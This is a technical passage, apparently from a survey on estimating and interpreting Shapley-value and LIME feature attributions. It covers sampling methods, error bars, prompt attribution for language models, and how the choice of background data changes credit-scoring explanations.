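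### Sampling coalitions in pairs

Evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features, improves the estimates with little extra computation. In the loan example, coalition U gives an estimate of 0.18 for card use. Its complement, L with H, has a value of 0.20, and subtracting that from the total of 0.50 gives a second estimate of 0.30. The regression averages the two and returns 0.24, the exact score.

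The equivalent for permutation sampling is to follow each order with its reverse. U comes before H in one order and after it in the other, so a single pair gives the exact attribution. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that this works for any value function whose interactions involve at most two features. They also proved that paired Kernel SHAP is exact for such functions once it has enough coalitions to determine a solution.

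Averaging over one feature order and its reverse does not guarantee exact SHAP values when three features interact. If an effect of 0.12 appears only when all three features are present, each should get 0.04. The average instead gives 0.06 to the first and last features and nothing to the middle one, so the estimator has to average over more pairs of orders.

In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the squared error of their regression estimator by a factor of roughly four or more at every budget. Pairing does not always help. For unbiased estimators that weight coalition values directly, Li, Yu and Low (2026) proved in *Adalina* that pairing reduces error if the product of a coalition's value and its complement's value is positive on average. A probability of default is never negative, so this condition holds for a lender's risk score unless one value in every pair is zero.

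### Better sampling and better approximations

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that the leading error of a wide class of seemingly different estimators depends on how often the estimator draws each coalition and on its surrogate, a simpler function that approximates the value function and whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Only the difference between the value function and the surrogate contributes to this error. Kernel SHAP's surrogate is the additive function it fits by regression.

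**Leverage SHAP** samples coalitions using leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row of a regression matters to the solution. Musco and Witter proved that these scores give every coalition size the same total probability, so the method picks a size at random and then a random coalition of that size. With 30 features, Kernel SHAP's weights make it almost eight times as likely to sample a coalition of one feature as a coalition of 15.

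The number of coalitions in their guarantee grows in proportion to $d\log(d/\delta) + d/(\epsilon\delta)$. With probability $1 - \delta$, the estimate $\tilde\phi$ then satisfies

$$\lVert\tilde\phi - \phi\rVert^2 \le \epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

Here $\lVert\phi\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared scores, and $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive function fits the value function. If the value function is additive, $\gamma$ is zero and the estimate is exact. In the loan example $\gamma$ is about 0.40, so $\epsilon = 0.1$ allows a total error of about 0.064. This exceeds the 0.04 gap between U and L, so even this guarantee would not ensure that they are ranked correctly.

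Musco and Witter compared the methods on eight datasets with a budget of ten coalitions per feature. They measured relative squared error, the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared scores. On the Adult census data, the median was 0.0010 for Leverage SHAP and 0.0049 for the SHAP package's optimised Kernel SHAP. On a larger dataset about communities, the medians were 0.0092 and 0.0161. Averaged over the datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of optimised Kernel SHAP.

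**Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo** improves the surrogate. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use the linearity axiom to split each score into two parts:

$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(g) + \phi_i(v - g)$$

The surrogate $g$ can be an ensemble of decision trees that predicts a coalition's value from the features it contains. The exact Shapley values of $g$ are quick to compute, so sampling only has to estimate the remainder. The method stays model-agnostic because the trees approximate the value function, which can come from any kind of model.

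Correcting the trees on the same coalitions used to train them would understate the remainder. Witter and colleagues therefore divide the sample into ten parts, train on nine and correct on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for correction. They prove that the estimates are unbiased and that the error shrinks as the surrogate fits better. The table gives their results for 40 coalitions per feature, averaged over eight datasets. The last column is the square root of the error, which expresses it as a share of the overall size of the scores.

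| Estimator | Mean relative squared error | As a share of the scores' size |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.00148 | 3.8% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.00088 | 3.0% |
| Regression-adjusted, linear surrogate | 0.00054 | 2.3% |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 | 2.1% |
| Regression-adjusted, tree surrogate | 0.00014 | 1.2% |

The test design may explain part of the tree surrogate's lead. For datasets with 30 or more features, Witter and colleagues explained random forests because they needed models whose exact Shapley values could be computed. This may favor the surrogate, since trees approximate other trees well. But on the Adult data they explained a neural network, and the tree surrogate's mean error was still about 30 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. When very few feature combinations are sampled, the tree surrogate has too little data to fit well, and Kernel SHAP is more accurate.

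**PolySHAP** (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) replaces Kernel SHAP's additive function with a polynomial that includes interactions. It fits the polynomial to the sampled coalitions, then divides each interaction's coefficient equally among its features. In the loan example, a polynomial with pairwise terms recovers $0.20L + 0.18U + 0.12UH$, so card use gets $0.18 + 0.12/2 = 0.24$. *PolySHAP* proves that the estimates equal the exact Shapley values once the sample includes every coalition, whichever interactions the polynomial contains.

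They also proved that paired Kernel SHAP gives exactly the same scores as paired PolySHAP with all two-feature interactions, provided the sample is large enough to fit them. This explains why pairing helps so much, and it means that PolySHAP improves on paired Kernel SHAP only by adding interactions of three or more features. The method needs to sample more coalitions than the polynomial has terms, and a full third-order polynomial has 4,525 terms for 30 features and more than 170,000 for 101.

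Fumagalli and colleagues tested budgets of up to 20,000 coalitions on 15 explanation tasks. Third-order PolySHAP had the lowest mean squared error on five of the tabular datasets, which had 8 to 30 features. With 60 or more features, the budget covered only some of the interactions, and the gains were modest. Only the tree surrogate came close to PolySHAP's accuracy, though it did poorly on one synthetic task.

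**Adalina** is designed for problems with very many features, where memory is also a constraint. Its memory use grows in proportion to $d$, while some earlier methods need $d^2$. Li and colleagues proved that if no coalition value exceeds $C$ in size, then

$$\frac{4\,d\,D\,C^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

coalitions keep the total error below $\epsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, where $D$ stays below about 10 for Shapley values. With 30 features, outputs between 0 and 1, a total error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 1.2 million coalitions. Subtracting 0.5 from every output leaves the Shapley values unchanged but halves $C$, which reduces the number to about 300,000. Adalina takes this idea further. As it samples, it learns a function whose own Shapley values are all zero and subtracts it to make the remaining values smaller. Li and colleagues proved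 that this lowers the mean squared error, and in their experiments the method performed well across different value functions.

### Error bars for Shapley estimates

A user who sees only the scores cannot tell whether the budget was large enough. Permutation sampling makes it easy to add error bars, because each order gives an independent contribution for every feature. With ten orders, the standard error for card use is $0.06/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.019, so a 95 per cent interval around the exact score runs from about 0.20 to 0.28.

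In practice, the estimator has to calculate the spread from the same sample as the scores. In the 1-in-16 case where U comes before H in all four orders, every contribution is 0.18, so the estimated spread and the width of the error bar are zero even though the score is wrong.

*Improving KernelSHAP* introduced uncertainty estimates for Kernel SHAP and a rule for stopping once they are small enough. Mayer and Wüthrich later proved that the errors approach a normal distribution and shrink with the square root of the sample size, and they gave a formula for the standard error. In a four-feature example with 1,000 runs at each of several sample sizes, the formula closely matched the actual variation between runs, even at the smallest size of 256 draws. *SHAP@k* (2023) aims to identify the top $k$ features with a chosen probability, so the estimator can stop before every score is precise.

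These formulas assume that the estimator can draw the same coalition more than once. Software that never repeats a coalition needs a different calculation, because its sampling error falls to zero once it has evaluated every coalition. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the evaluated coalitions many times and measures how much the scores vary, would still give a nonzero error then.

*Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (Aanes, 2026) borrows a solution from survey statistics. If a coalition had probability $\pi$ of entering the original sample, the number of times it appears in a resample should have a variance of $1 - \pi$, so coalitions that were certain to be included add no uncertainty. Aanes tested two methods built on this principle, the existing Doubled half bootstrap and a new Symmetric bootstrap, in two simulations.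 The new method did at least as well as the older one, but the evidence is still narrow because both simulations used the same life-expectancy dataset.

BayesSHAP takes another approach. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, treat the regression as a Bayesian model and report a credible interval, a range that contains the score with a stated probability under that model. BayesLIME does the same for LIME. From a small initial sample of size $n_0$, their method predicts how many more evaluations an explanation needs:

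$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/z)^2} - n_0$$

Here $s^2$ is the average weighted squared error of the fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, $W$ is the desired margin of error and $z$ is the normal multiplier, which is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With $s^2 = 0.01$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$, $W = 0.02$ and 100 initial evaluations, the formula gives about 670 more evaluations. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the total number of evaluations.

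In an example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, 100 altered copies gave overlapping intervals, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, being female clearly mattered most. However, BayesSHAP treats the misfit of the additive function as random noise. If it evaluated each coalition in the loan example once, the differences of 0.06 would remain, so it would report uncertainty about the scores even though those evaluations had already determined them.

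### LIME's sampling error and its width

LIME has the same kind of error, because it draws its altered copies at random. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) therefore treats LIME's coefficients as random, and Garreau and von Luxburg advise using as many copies as possible. But the number of copies can overstate how much data supports an explanation, because LIME gives distant copies little weight.

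Suppose LIME makes 5,000 copies of a record with ten features, replacing each feature with probability one-half. It weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D^2$ is the number of replaced features and $\sigma$ is the width. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 5,000 copies are as informative as about 4,290 equally weighted copies when $\sigma$ is 2, about 720 when it is 1, and 7 when it is 0.5.

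A wider neighbourhood therefore gives steadier scores, but it also changes what they measure, as in the earlier loan example. *OptiLIME* (2020) found the same trade-off on a toy dataset, where a wider neighbourhood made the scores more stable but worsened the linear model's fit. It proposes choosing the width to balance stability and fit.

There is no agreed way to set the neighbourhood's width. *BayLIME* (2020) warns that changing it can reverse an explanation, and *Green LIME* (2025) says the choice is still debated. Explanations are most sensitive to the width near a decision boundary. *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) illustrates this with a model in which one class lies in a band between two regions of the other. Deep inside a region, narrow and wide neighbourhoods give similar attributions, but near the edge of the band the attributions differ greatly. Explanations for applicants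 close to a lender's cut-off have the same problem if LIME explains the decision rather than the score.

### Fixed coalitions in place of random ones

Kelodjou and colleagues wanted to stop Kernel SHAP from giving different answers on repeated runs. They ran it 20 times on one record from a dataset of dry beans, sampling 200 feature combinations each time, to find the four most important features. The overlap between the resulting lists was 0.74, where 1 means the lists are identical.

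ST-SHAP groups coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains those with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions, Kernel SHAP completes the first two layers and draws the other 960 coalitions at random from all the remaining layers. ST-SHAP also completes the third layer and draws only 50 at random. With a budget of exactly 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP completes whole layers and draws none at random, so every run gives the same scores.

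The scores may still be wrong, however, and repeating the run will no longer expose the error. With layer 1 alone, the method averages the effect of adding each feature to the empty coalition and the effect of removing it from the full one. It then shifts every score by the same amount so that they sum to the right total. Suppose a model has four features and its only effect is 0.12, which appears when the first three are all present. The Shapley values are 0.04 for each of those three and zero for the fourth. Layer 1 gives 0.045 to each of the three and −0.015 to the fourth, which the model ignores. These scores are stable, but they violate the null-player axiom, so they measure something other than Shapley values.

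How much this matters varies from model to model. Kelodjou and colleagues compared layer 1 with exact SHAP values using Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. On the Boston housing data, it averaged between 0.91 and 0.96 for three types of model. For a random forest on credit-card defaults, tested on only ten customers, it averaged 0.64, which means that about 18 per cent of feature pairs were in the opposite order. The sizes of the scores agreed even less, with an average $R^2$ of 0.02, which is hardly better than giving every feature the same score.

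### Attributing a language model's answer to its prompt

Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models, treating the words, sentences or other parts of a prompt as the features. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) alters the components of a prompt and uses regression to estimate how each affects performance. Evaluating a coalition means running the model on a prompt with parts missing, which is far slower than scoring a row of a table. The output may also vary for the same prompt, because most systems choose words partly at random.

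Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, measure the value of a coalition of features by how similar the model's answer is to its answer to the full prompt. They show that randomness in the answers can break the efficiency axiom, which requires the features' scores to add up to the difference in value between the full prompt and the empty coalition. When the exact Shapley formula is summed over all features, each intermediate coalition's value is both added and subtracted, so it cancels out. If the software calls the model separately each time, the added and subtracted values can differ, and the scores no longer add up to the required total.

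Storing and reusing each coalition's first answer makes the scores satisfy the axioms again and reduces the number of model calls. But the scores then describe one random set of answers and can make the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging the answers from several calls per coalition estimates the expected value instead. If the software also stores those averages, the scores add up again. The table applies Naudot and colleagues' formulas to a prompt with ten parts, with one answer per call.

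| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| Exact formula, new call every time | 10,240 |
| Exact formula, stored answers | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three parts | 64 |
| Remove one part at a time | 11 |

With ten repetitions per coalition, the second row again needs 10,240 calls. The sliding-window method computes Shapley values within each group of three neighbouring parts, keeping all other parts present, and then averages over the groups. The scores therefore depend on the order of the parts. In the loan example, a window of two gives card use a score of 0.27 if the order is L, U, H and 0.30 if it is U, L, H.

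Naudot and colleagues tested the methods by asking GPT-4.1 mini to name a disease from a list of symptoms. The method that reused stored answers agreed most consistently with the full calculation, while the results of removing one symptom at a time varied with the number of symptoms. The full calculation also used random answers, so some of the disagreement comes from noise in the benchmark.

Another way to avoid random answers is to keep the original answer fixed and measure the probability the model assigns to it under each shortened prompt. The model can score every word of the answer in one pass, without generating anything. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) uses this method to attribute every word of an answer from a model that takes both images and text. For an input of $L$ tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that the model processes) and an answer of $T$ tokens, each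 pass takes $(L+T)/L$ times as much computation as processing the input alone. With an input of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 100, that is 10 per cent more.

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that holding the answer's wording fixed can give a prompt sentence a high score even when removing it does not change the answer's meaning. Without that sentence, the model may express the same idea in other words, which makes the original wording much less probable. The method also needs the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

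*RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids this by using a smaller, open model to score the large model's answer, so the large model runs only once. *TokenShapley* (2025) uses a nearest-neighbour model, which compares stored examples and allows exact Shapley values to be computed without random sampling. Both methods save much computation, but their scores describe the substitute model, and more samples cannot correct any difference between it and the original.

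## How the choice of comparison data changes the answer

Exact computation removes sampling error, but the scores still depend on the background data. In the loan example, the exact scores against the reference record (0,0,0) are 0.20 for late payments (L), 0.24 for high card use (U) and 0.06 for short credit history (H).

Now suppose the reference record has high card use, (0,1,0). Its risk is 0.28, compared with the applicant's 0.60, so the scores have to account for a difference of 0.32 instead of 0.50. Both records have U = 1, so card use scores zero. With U fixed at 1, the model becomes

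$$f = 0.28 + 0.20L + 0.12H$$

Under the second reference, no interaction is left to divide, so late payments score 0.20 and short history scores 0.12. Card use, the leading feature under the first reference, now scores zero. Both calculations are exact. The first explains why the applicant is riskier than a customer with a clean record, and the second explains why they are riskier than a customer who also uses most of their card limit.

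If a share $p$ of the background is (0,1,0) and the rest is (0,0,0), averaging the two sets of scores gives $0.24(1-p)$ for card use, $0.06(1+p)$ for short history and 0.20 for late payments. Late payments overtake card use once $p$ exceeds one-sixth. Two lenders using the same model for the same applicant would therefore name different main reasons if heavy card users made up 10 per cent of one lender's background and 20 per cent of the other's. The first would name card use and the second late payments.

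### Three value functions

A background can enter the calculation in three ways, which differ in where the values for absent features come from. The *baseline* value function takes them from one reference record, and the *marginal* value function averages over all background records, whether or not they resemble the applicant. The *conditional* value function averages only over background records $Z$ that match the applicant on the coalition:

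$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(Z) \mid Z_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Many papers call the marginal version *interventional*, because it sets some of the model's inputs and leaves the distribution of the others alone.

A small customer file shows how the three treat correlated features. Suppose all eight combinations of L, U and H are equally common. A fourth column, D, holds a second credit bureau's record of card use and always equals U. The model ignores D.

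Under the marginal value function, D scores zero because the model doesn't use it, and card use (U) leads with 0.135, followed by late payments with 0.10. Under the conditional value function, knowing that D is 1 means knowing that U is 1 too, so adding D to a coalition without U raises the average prediction just as much as adding U would. The two columns therefore get 0.065 each, which puts late payments first. If the lender deleted column D, the conditional scores would match the marginal ones, because the other three features are independent, and card use would lead again.

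Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive this effect for any feature with an exact copy. They point out that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could report different numbers because only one counted a redundant column as a feature.

The marginal and baseline versions can instead create impossible records, because they combine the applicant's values with someone else's. Suppose a second version of the model adds 0.40 to the risk whenever U is 1 and D is 0. No customer has that combination, so both models give every real customer the same score. The table compares the two models' attributions for the applicant, using (0,0,0,0) as the baseline record.

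| Model | Value function | L | U | H | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores D | Baseline | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Ignores D | Marginal | 0.10 | 0.135 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Ignores D | Conditional | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.05 | 0.065 |
| With the extra rule | Baseline | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.06 | −0.20 |
| With the extra rule | Marginal | 0.10 | 0.235 | 0.045 | −0.10 |
| With the extra rule | Conditional | 0.10 | 0.065 | 0.05 | 0.065 |

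The extra rule adds 0.20 to card use's baseline score and 0.10 to its marginal score, even though the rule never affects a customer. The conditional scores stay the same because their value function only uses records that exist.

Real models rarely contain such a rule on purpose, but they must still return an output for combinations that were absent from the training data. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with features $x_1$, $x_2$ and their product $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Replacing $x_3$ alone almost always breaks the equation, so the explanation depends on how the model extrapolates. They also cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real records but behaved differently on the combined records that Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations looked fair.

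### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that SHAP values should be defined with marginal averages instead.

Janzing and colleagues' first premise is that an attribution should explain the model that produces the output. The model's inputs cause its output, no matter how the corresponding characteristics affect one another in real people. The researchers therefore distinguish a person's true features from the values entered into the model, which someone could change without changing the person.

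Their second premise is that fixing some inputs should leave the others unaffected. Customers who use a lot of their card limit may also pay late more often, so *observing* high card use changes what we expect about late payments. *Setting* the card-use input to 1 does not. In the notation of the causality researcher Judea Pearl, where "do" means setting a value,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\, X_{N \setminus S})\bigr]$$

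The right-hand side is the marginal value function. If both premises hold, estimating the conditional averages more accurately moves SHAP values further from the correct answer.

Sundararajan and Najmi also object to conditional attributions, because they want any feature that the model never uses to score zero. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The conditional method gave non-zero scores to the other seven.

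Averaging only over patients with the same values also failed when values were rare, because a value that no other patient has identifies the patient on its own. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data, all ten features received identical attributions. Averaging over patients with similar values avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how similar the values must be.

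The argument for conditional attributions is that, for some purposes, a feature should get a score even if the model does not use it directly. A lender's model, for example, can use neighbourhood as a proxy for race without having race as an input. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, illustrate this with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not use body mass index, but the conditional method still gave that feature a score because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs. The same method could reveal that a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers had removed. The researchers note that an ordinary correlation analysis could find this too.

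They also work through a model, $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with features that average zero. For an input of (1,1,1), the marginal scores are 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with equal variances and have correlation $\rho$, the conditional scores are

$$\phi_2 = 2 + \frac{\rho}{2}, \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \frac{\rho}{2}$$

At a correlation of 1 both equal 2.5. The data then cannot tell the two features apart, although the model gives them different weights.

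Chen, Janizek and colleagues describe marginal attributions as "true to the model" and conditional ones as "true to the data". They tested each on a task meant to suit it and concluded that the right choice depends on the application.

For the first test, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by their scores, then replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in output from replacing the feature with its average. The experiments by Janzing and colleagues have the same limitation, because they measured errors against this quantity. These tests illustrate what marginal scores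 measure, but they can't show that it is the right thing to measure.

The second test used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they gave some credit to genes the model had dropped.

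Switching to an Elastic Net regression had a similar benefit. This model spreads weight across correlated features during training, and its marginal scores also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional scores took six hours. A researcher studying the genes can switch models, but a declined applicant needs an explanation of the model the lender used.

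Kumar and colleagues accept the objections to both conditional and marginal scores and call the choice a "catch-22". Conditional scores require a model of how the features depend on one another, which may mean estimating a different distribution for each of the $2^d$ coalitions. Marginal scores depend on how the model behaves where it has little or no data. They conclude that Shapley values are a poor general-purpose measure of feature importance.

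Causal knowledge can resolve some cases. Kumar and colleagues discuss a method by Frye and other researchers that counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If D is a copy of U, then U must come first, D adds nothing, and the conditional scores become 0.13 for card use, 0.10 for late payments and 0.05 for short history. But the answer then depends on which causal relationships the analyst knows. More recently, *shapr* (2025) offers software for conditional Shapley values in R and Python, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that feature importance needs causal context.

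Janzing and colleagues' first premise is reasonable for an applicant who wants to know why a lender's model gave them their score, because a conditional attribution could give weight to a feature the model never used. Their second premise is harder to accept without checking, because marginal attributions may depend on records that no applicant could have.

Treating closely linked columns as one feature can remove much of the disagreement. If U and D form a single block in the example, the software always replaces them together and never creates a record in which they differ. The marginal and conditional methods then both give 0.135 to the block, 0.10 to late payments and 0.045 to short history, with or without the extra rule. They agree because the block is independent of the other features, but in real data some dependence between blocks usually remains.

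### Which approved applicants to compare with

After a lender has chosen a value function and grouped its features, it still has to choose the comparison records. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much that choice matters for declined applicants. They simulated credit-bureau records so they could set each applicant's true default risk and compare it with the model's estimate.

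The simulation ran five times with 300,000 records each, and about 8.7 per cent of applicants defaulted. The model was an ensemble of decision trees that declined the riskiest 20 per cent. The features were grouped into six blocks: revolving credit (mainly credit cards), delinquency, age of the credit file, recent credit applications, instalment debt and public records. Card limit, balance and utilisation went into one block because any two of them determine the third.

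In each run, they explained 400 declined applicants by comparing each with 50 applicants who had only just passed. Six blocks give 64 coalitions, so one explanation took at most 3,200 model evaluations and had no error from sampling coalitions. They chose the 50 references in two ways:

- **Score band.** They drew 50 applicants at random from everyone whose estimated risk was just below the cut-off, a group of more than 2,000.
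- **Proximity.** From the same group, they took the 50 who most often ended up in the same leaves of the model's trees as the declined applicant. These people resemble the applicant on the features that the model uses.

Switching from score-band to proximity references changed the leading block for 32 per cent of applicants. The typical rank correlation between an applicant's two sets of scores was 0.67.

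Errors in the model mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula and kept the same references, the leading block changed for 6.8 per cent of applicants, about a fifth as many as when they changed the references. Refitting the model with two other software libraries, again with the same references, changed the leading block for 3 to 6 per cent. However, a different library also changes who counts as having just passed, and only 78 to 87 per cent of the original references would still have been approved.

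Overall shares hide most of these changes. Delinquency was the leading block for 57 per cent of applicants with score-band references and 51 per cent with proximity references, while revolving credit's share rose from 26 to 33 per cent. A lender that monitored only these totals would see a modest shift, because the 11 per cent of applicants who moved from delinquency to revolving credit were partly offset by the 5 per cent who moved the other way.

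Some of the 32 per cent may be noise from drawing 50 score-band references at random, and a real lender's rate could be higher or lower than the simulated one. But the direction of the changes fits the arithmetic of the loan example. When references resemble the applicant on a feature, there is less difference to attribute to that feature. Among applicants whose leading block changed from delinquency to revolving credit, the proximity references had more delinquent accounts than the score-band references (1.02 on average, against 0.61) and lower card utilisation (38 per cent, against 53 per cent).

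Sudjianto and Burakov give an extreme example, an applicant they chose because the case had the largest change of its kind. The applicant had an account at least 90 days past due, had been delinquent one month earlier, and was using 53 per cent of a $30,809 card limit. The scores are in log-odds of default.

| Block | Score-band references | Proximity references |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
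| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The total difference is almost the same in both columns and means that the applicant's odds of default are nearly six times the references'. The score-band references used 53 per cent of their card limits on average, the same as the applicant, but only 54 per cent of them had been delinquent. Delinquency therefore accounts for more than the whole difference, and revolving credit appears slightly favourable. The proximity references had all been delinquent but used only 27 per cent of their limits, so revolving credit becomes the main reason for the difference.

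The score for file age could also mislead the applicant. Their oldest account was more than 24 years old, which people usually consider a strength, but it counted against them in the first column. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built in an interaction that makes newer files less risky when card use is high, and the score-band references had much newer files.

They also calculated how much each block adds to the estimate of an applicant's true default risk once the other five are known. This calculation uses a conditional average and doesn't involve applicants who passed. If the other blocks imply a 10 per cent risk and adding revolving credit raises it to 20 per cent, the odds increase by a factor of 2.25, or 0.81 in log-odds. For the applicant in the table, revolving credit added 1.05 and delinquency 2.01, so both were signs of higher risk. The score of −0.07 therefore means that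 the applicant's card borrowing was no worse than that of the people in the comparison, not that it was harmless.

Score-band references show how the applicant differs from people who narrowly passed, and proximity references show how they differ from similar people who passed. Both are reasonable choices. US credit rules allow several kinds of comparison, and the Shapley formula doesn't favor one.

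### Can one background serve every question?

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) proposes a standard background for the common question of why a prediction differs from the model's average. It suggests using real records whose predictions are close to that average.

To build the background, the software calculates the average prediction, $f_0$, and picks a fixed number of records whose predictions are closest to it. If the mean of those predictions differs from $f_0$, the software moves the selection window up or down to bring the mean as close as possible. The procedure involves no random draws, so it always returns the same background for a given model and dataset. The scores then add up to the applicant's prediction minus $f_0$, apart from any small remaining gap, which Hentschel recommends reporting.

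In the customer file above, the average risk is 0.32. The four combinations of L, U and H with risks closest to that average are (1,0,0) at 0.30, (1,0,1) at 0.30, (0,1,0) at 0.28 and (0,1,1) at 0.40, and their mean risk is also 0.32. When these four records are the comparison data, the applicant's scores are 0.10 for late payments, 0.135 for card use and 0.045 for short history, the same as with the whole file.

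In other models the two backgrounds disagree. One of Hentschel's examples is

$$f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$$

where both features are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 2. Because the model has no interactions, each feature's score is its own term minus that term's average over the background. Over the whole population the two terms average 2 and 0. Over Hentschel's background they average about 1.44 and 0.56, because records with a prediction near 2 tend to have a higher $x_2$.

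The input $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ has a prediction of 2.75. With the whole population as the background, the scores are 0.25 for $x_1$ and 0.50 for $x_2$. With Hentschel's background, they are about 0.81 and −0.06. Both sets add up to 0.75, the difference between the prediction and the baseline of 2, but $x_2$ has the larger score in the first set and $x_1$ in the second. Choosing a meaningful total therefore does not determine how to divide it between the features. Hentschel defends his division by arguing that each of his reference records is individually neutral, while the whole population mixes predictions far above and far below the average.

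Other questions need a different comparison. Suppose the lender declines anyone with a risk above 0.45, and the applicant asks why they were declined when others were approved. The approved record closest to the cut-off is (0,1,1), with a risk of 0.40. It differs from the applicant only in late payments, so late payments get the entire 0.20 difference in risk. Card use was the main reason the applicant's risk was above average, but it does not explain why this applicant was declined and the other was approved.

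The two questions need different backgrounds, because the scores add up to the prediction minus the background's average output. The background must average 0.32 to explain the gap from the average applicant and 0.40 to explain the gap from the closest approved record. Hentschel recognises this and describes other backgrounds for other questions, such as records near a classifier's decision boundary. His proposal is canonical only for comparisons with the average prediction.

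An applicant who wants to know what they could change may need a different background. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a reference record that matches the applicant on every feature they cannot change, such as age, so that those features score zero. If the loan applicant cannot quickly lengthen their credit history, the reference could be (0,0,1). Card use then scores 0.30 and late payments 0.20. Sundararajan and Najmi proved that baseline Shapley is the only attribution method that satisfies a particular set of axioms, but their theorem takes the reference record as given, so it does not help anyone choose one.

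Hentschel's background can also still produce impossible records, because the software combines the applicant's values with those of each reference person, even though every reference is a real person. If few people have predictions near the chosen level, the selection has to include people whose predictions are further from it.

Because the choice remains open, Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the assumptions behind their attributions, including the value function and the reference. For a lender, that would mean telling applicants who they were compared with, for example "applicants who narrowly passed and had a similar payment history". A lender could also set the procedure for choosing references before seeing any cases, so that nobody can pick the comparison that gives the most convenient reason.

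## How much explanations change when the same method is rerun

Suppose a lender wants to explain one model's score for one applicant against its whole customer file, using the marginal value function. These choices fix the attributions being estimated. If the file is too large to use in full, the software draws a random sample of rows as the background, and a second run draws different rows. This difference in background changes the attributions, in addition to any error from sampling coalitions.

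### The noise in 100 background rows

In the loan example, suppose 15 per cent of customers have high card use and no other risk factor (0,1,0), and the rest have no risk factors (0,0,0). With the whole file as the background, the applicant's exact scores are 0.204 for card use, 0.20 for late payments and 0.069 for short history. Card use ranks first only if heavy card users make up less than one-sixth of the background. A sample of 100 rows contains 15 heavy card users on average, but if it contains 17 or more, late payments rank first.

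The binomial distribution gives the probability of that mistake, and of two independent samples naming different leading features.

| Background rows | Samples that put late payments first | Pairs of samples that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 44% |
| 400 | 18% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 14% |
| 2,500 | 1% | 2% |

Every attribution behind this table uses all eight coalitions, so none of the disagreement comes from coalition sampling.

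An attribution against many rows is the average of the attributions against each row separately. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, used this to put error bars on Shapley values. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s single-row scores, a 95 per cent interval from $K$ randomly drawn rows is

$$\bar\phi_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

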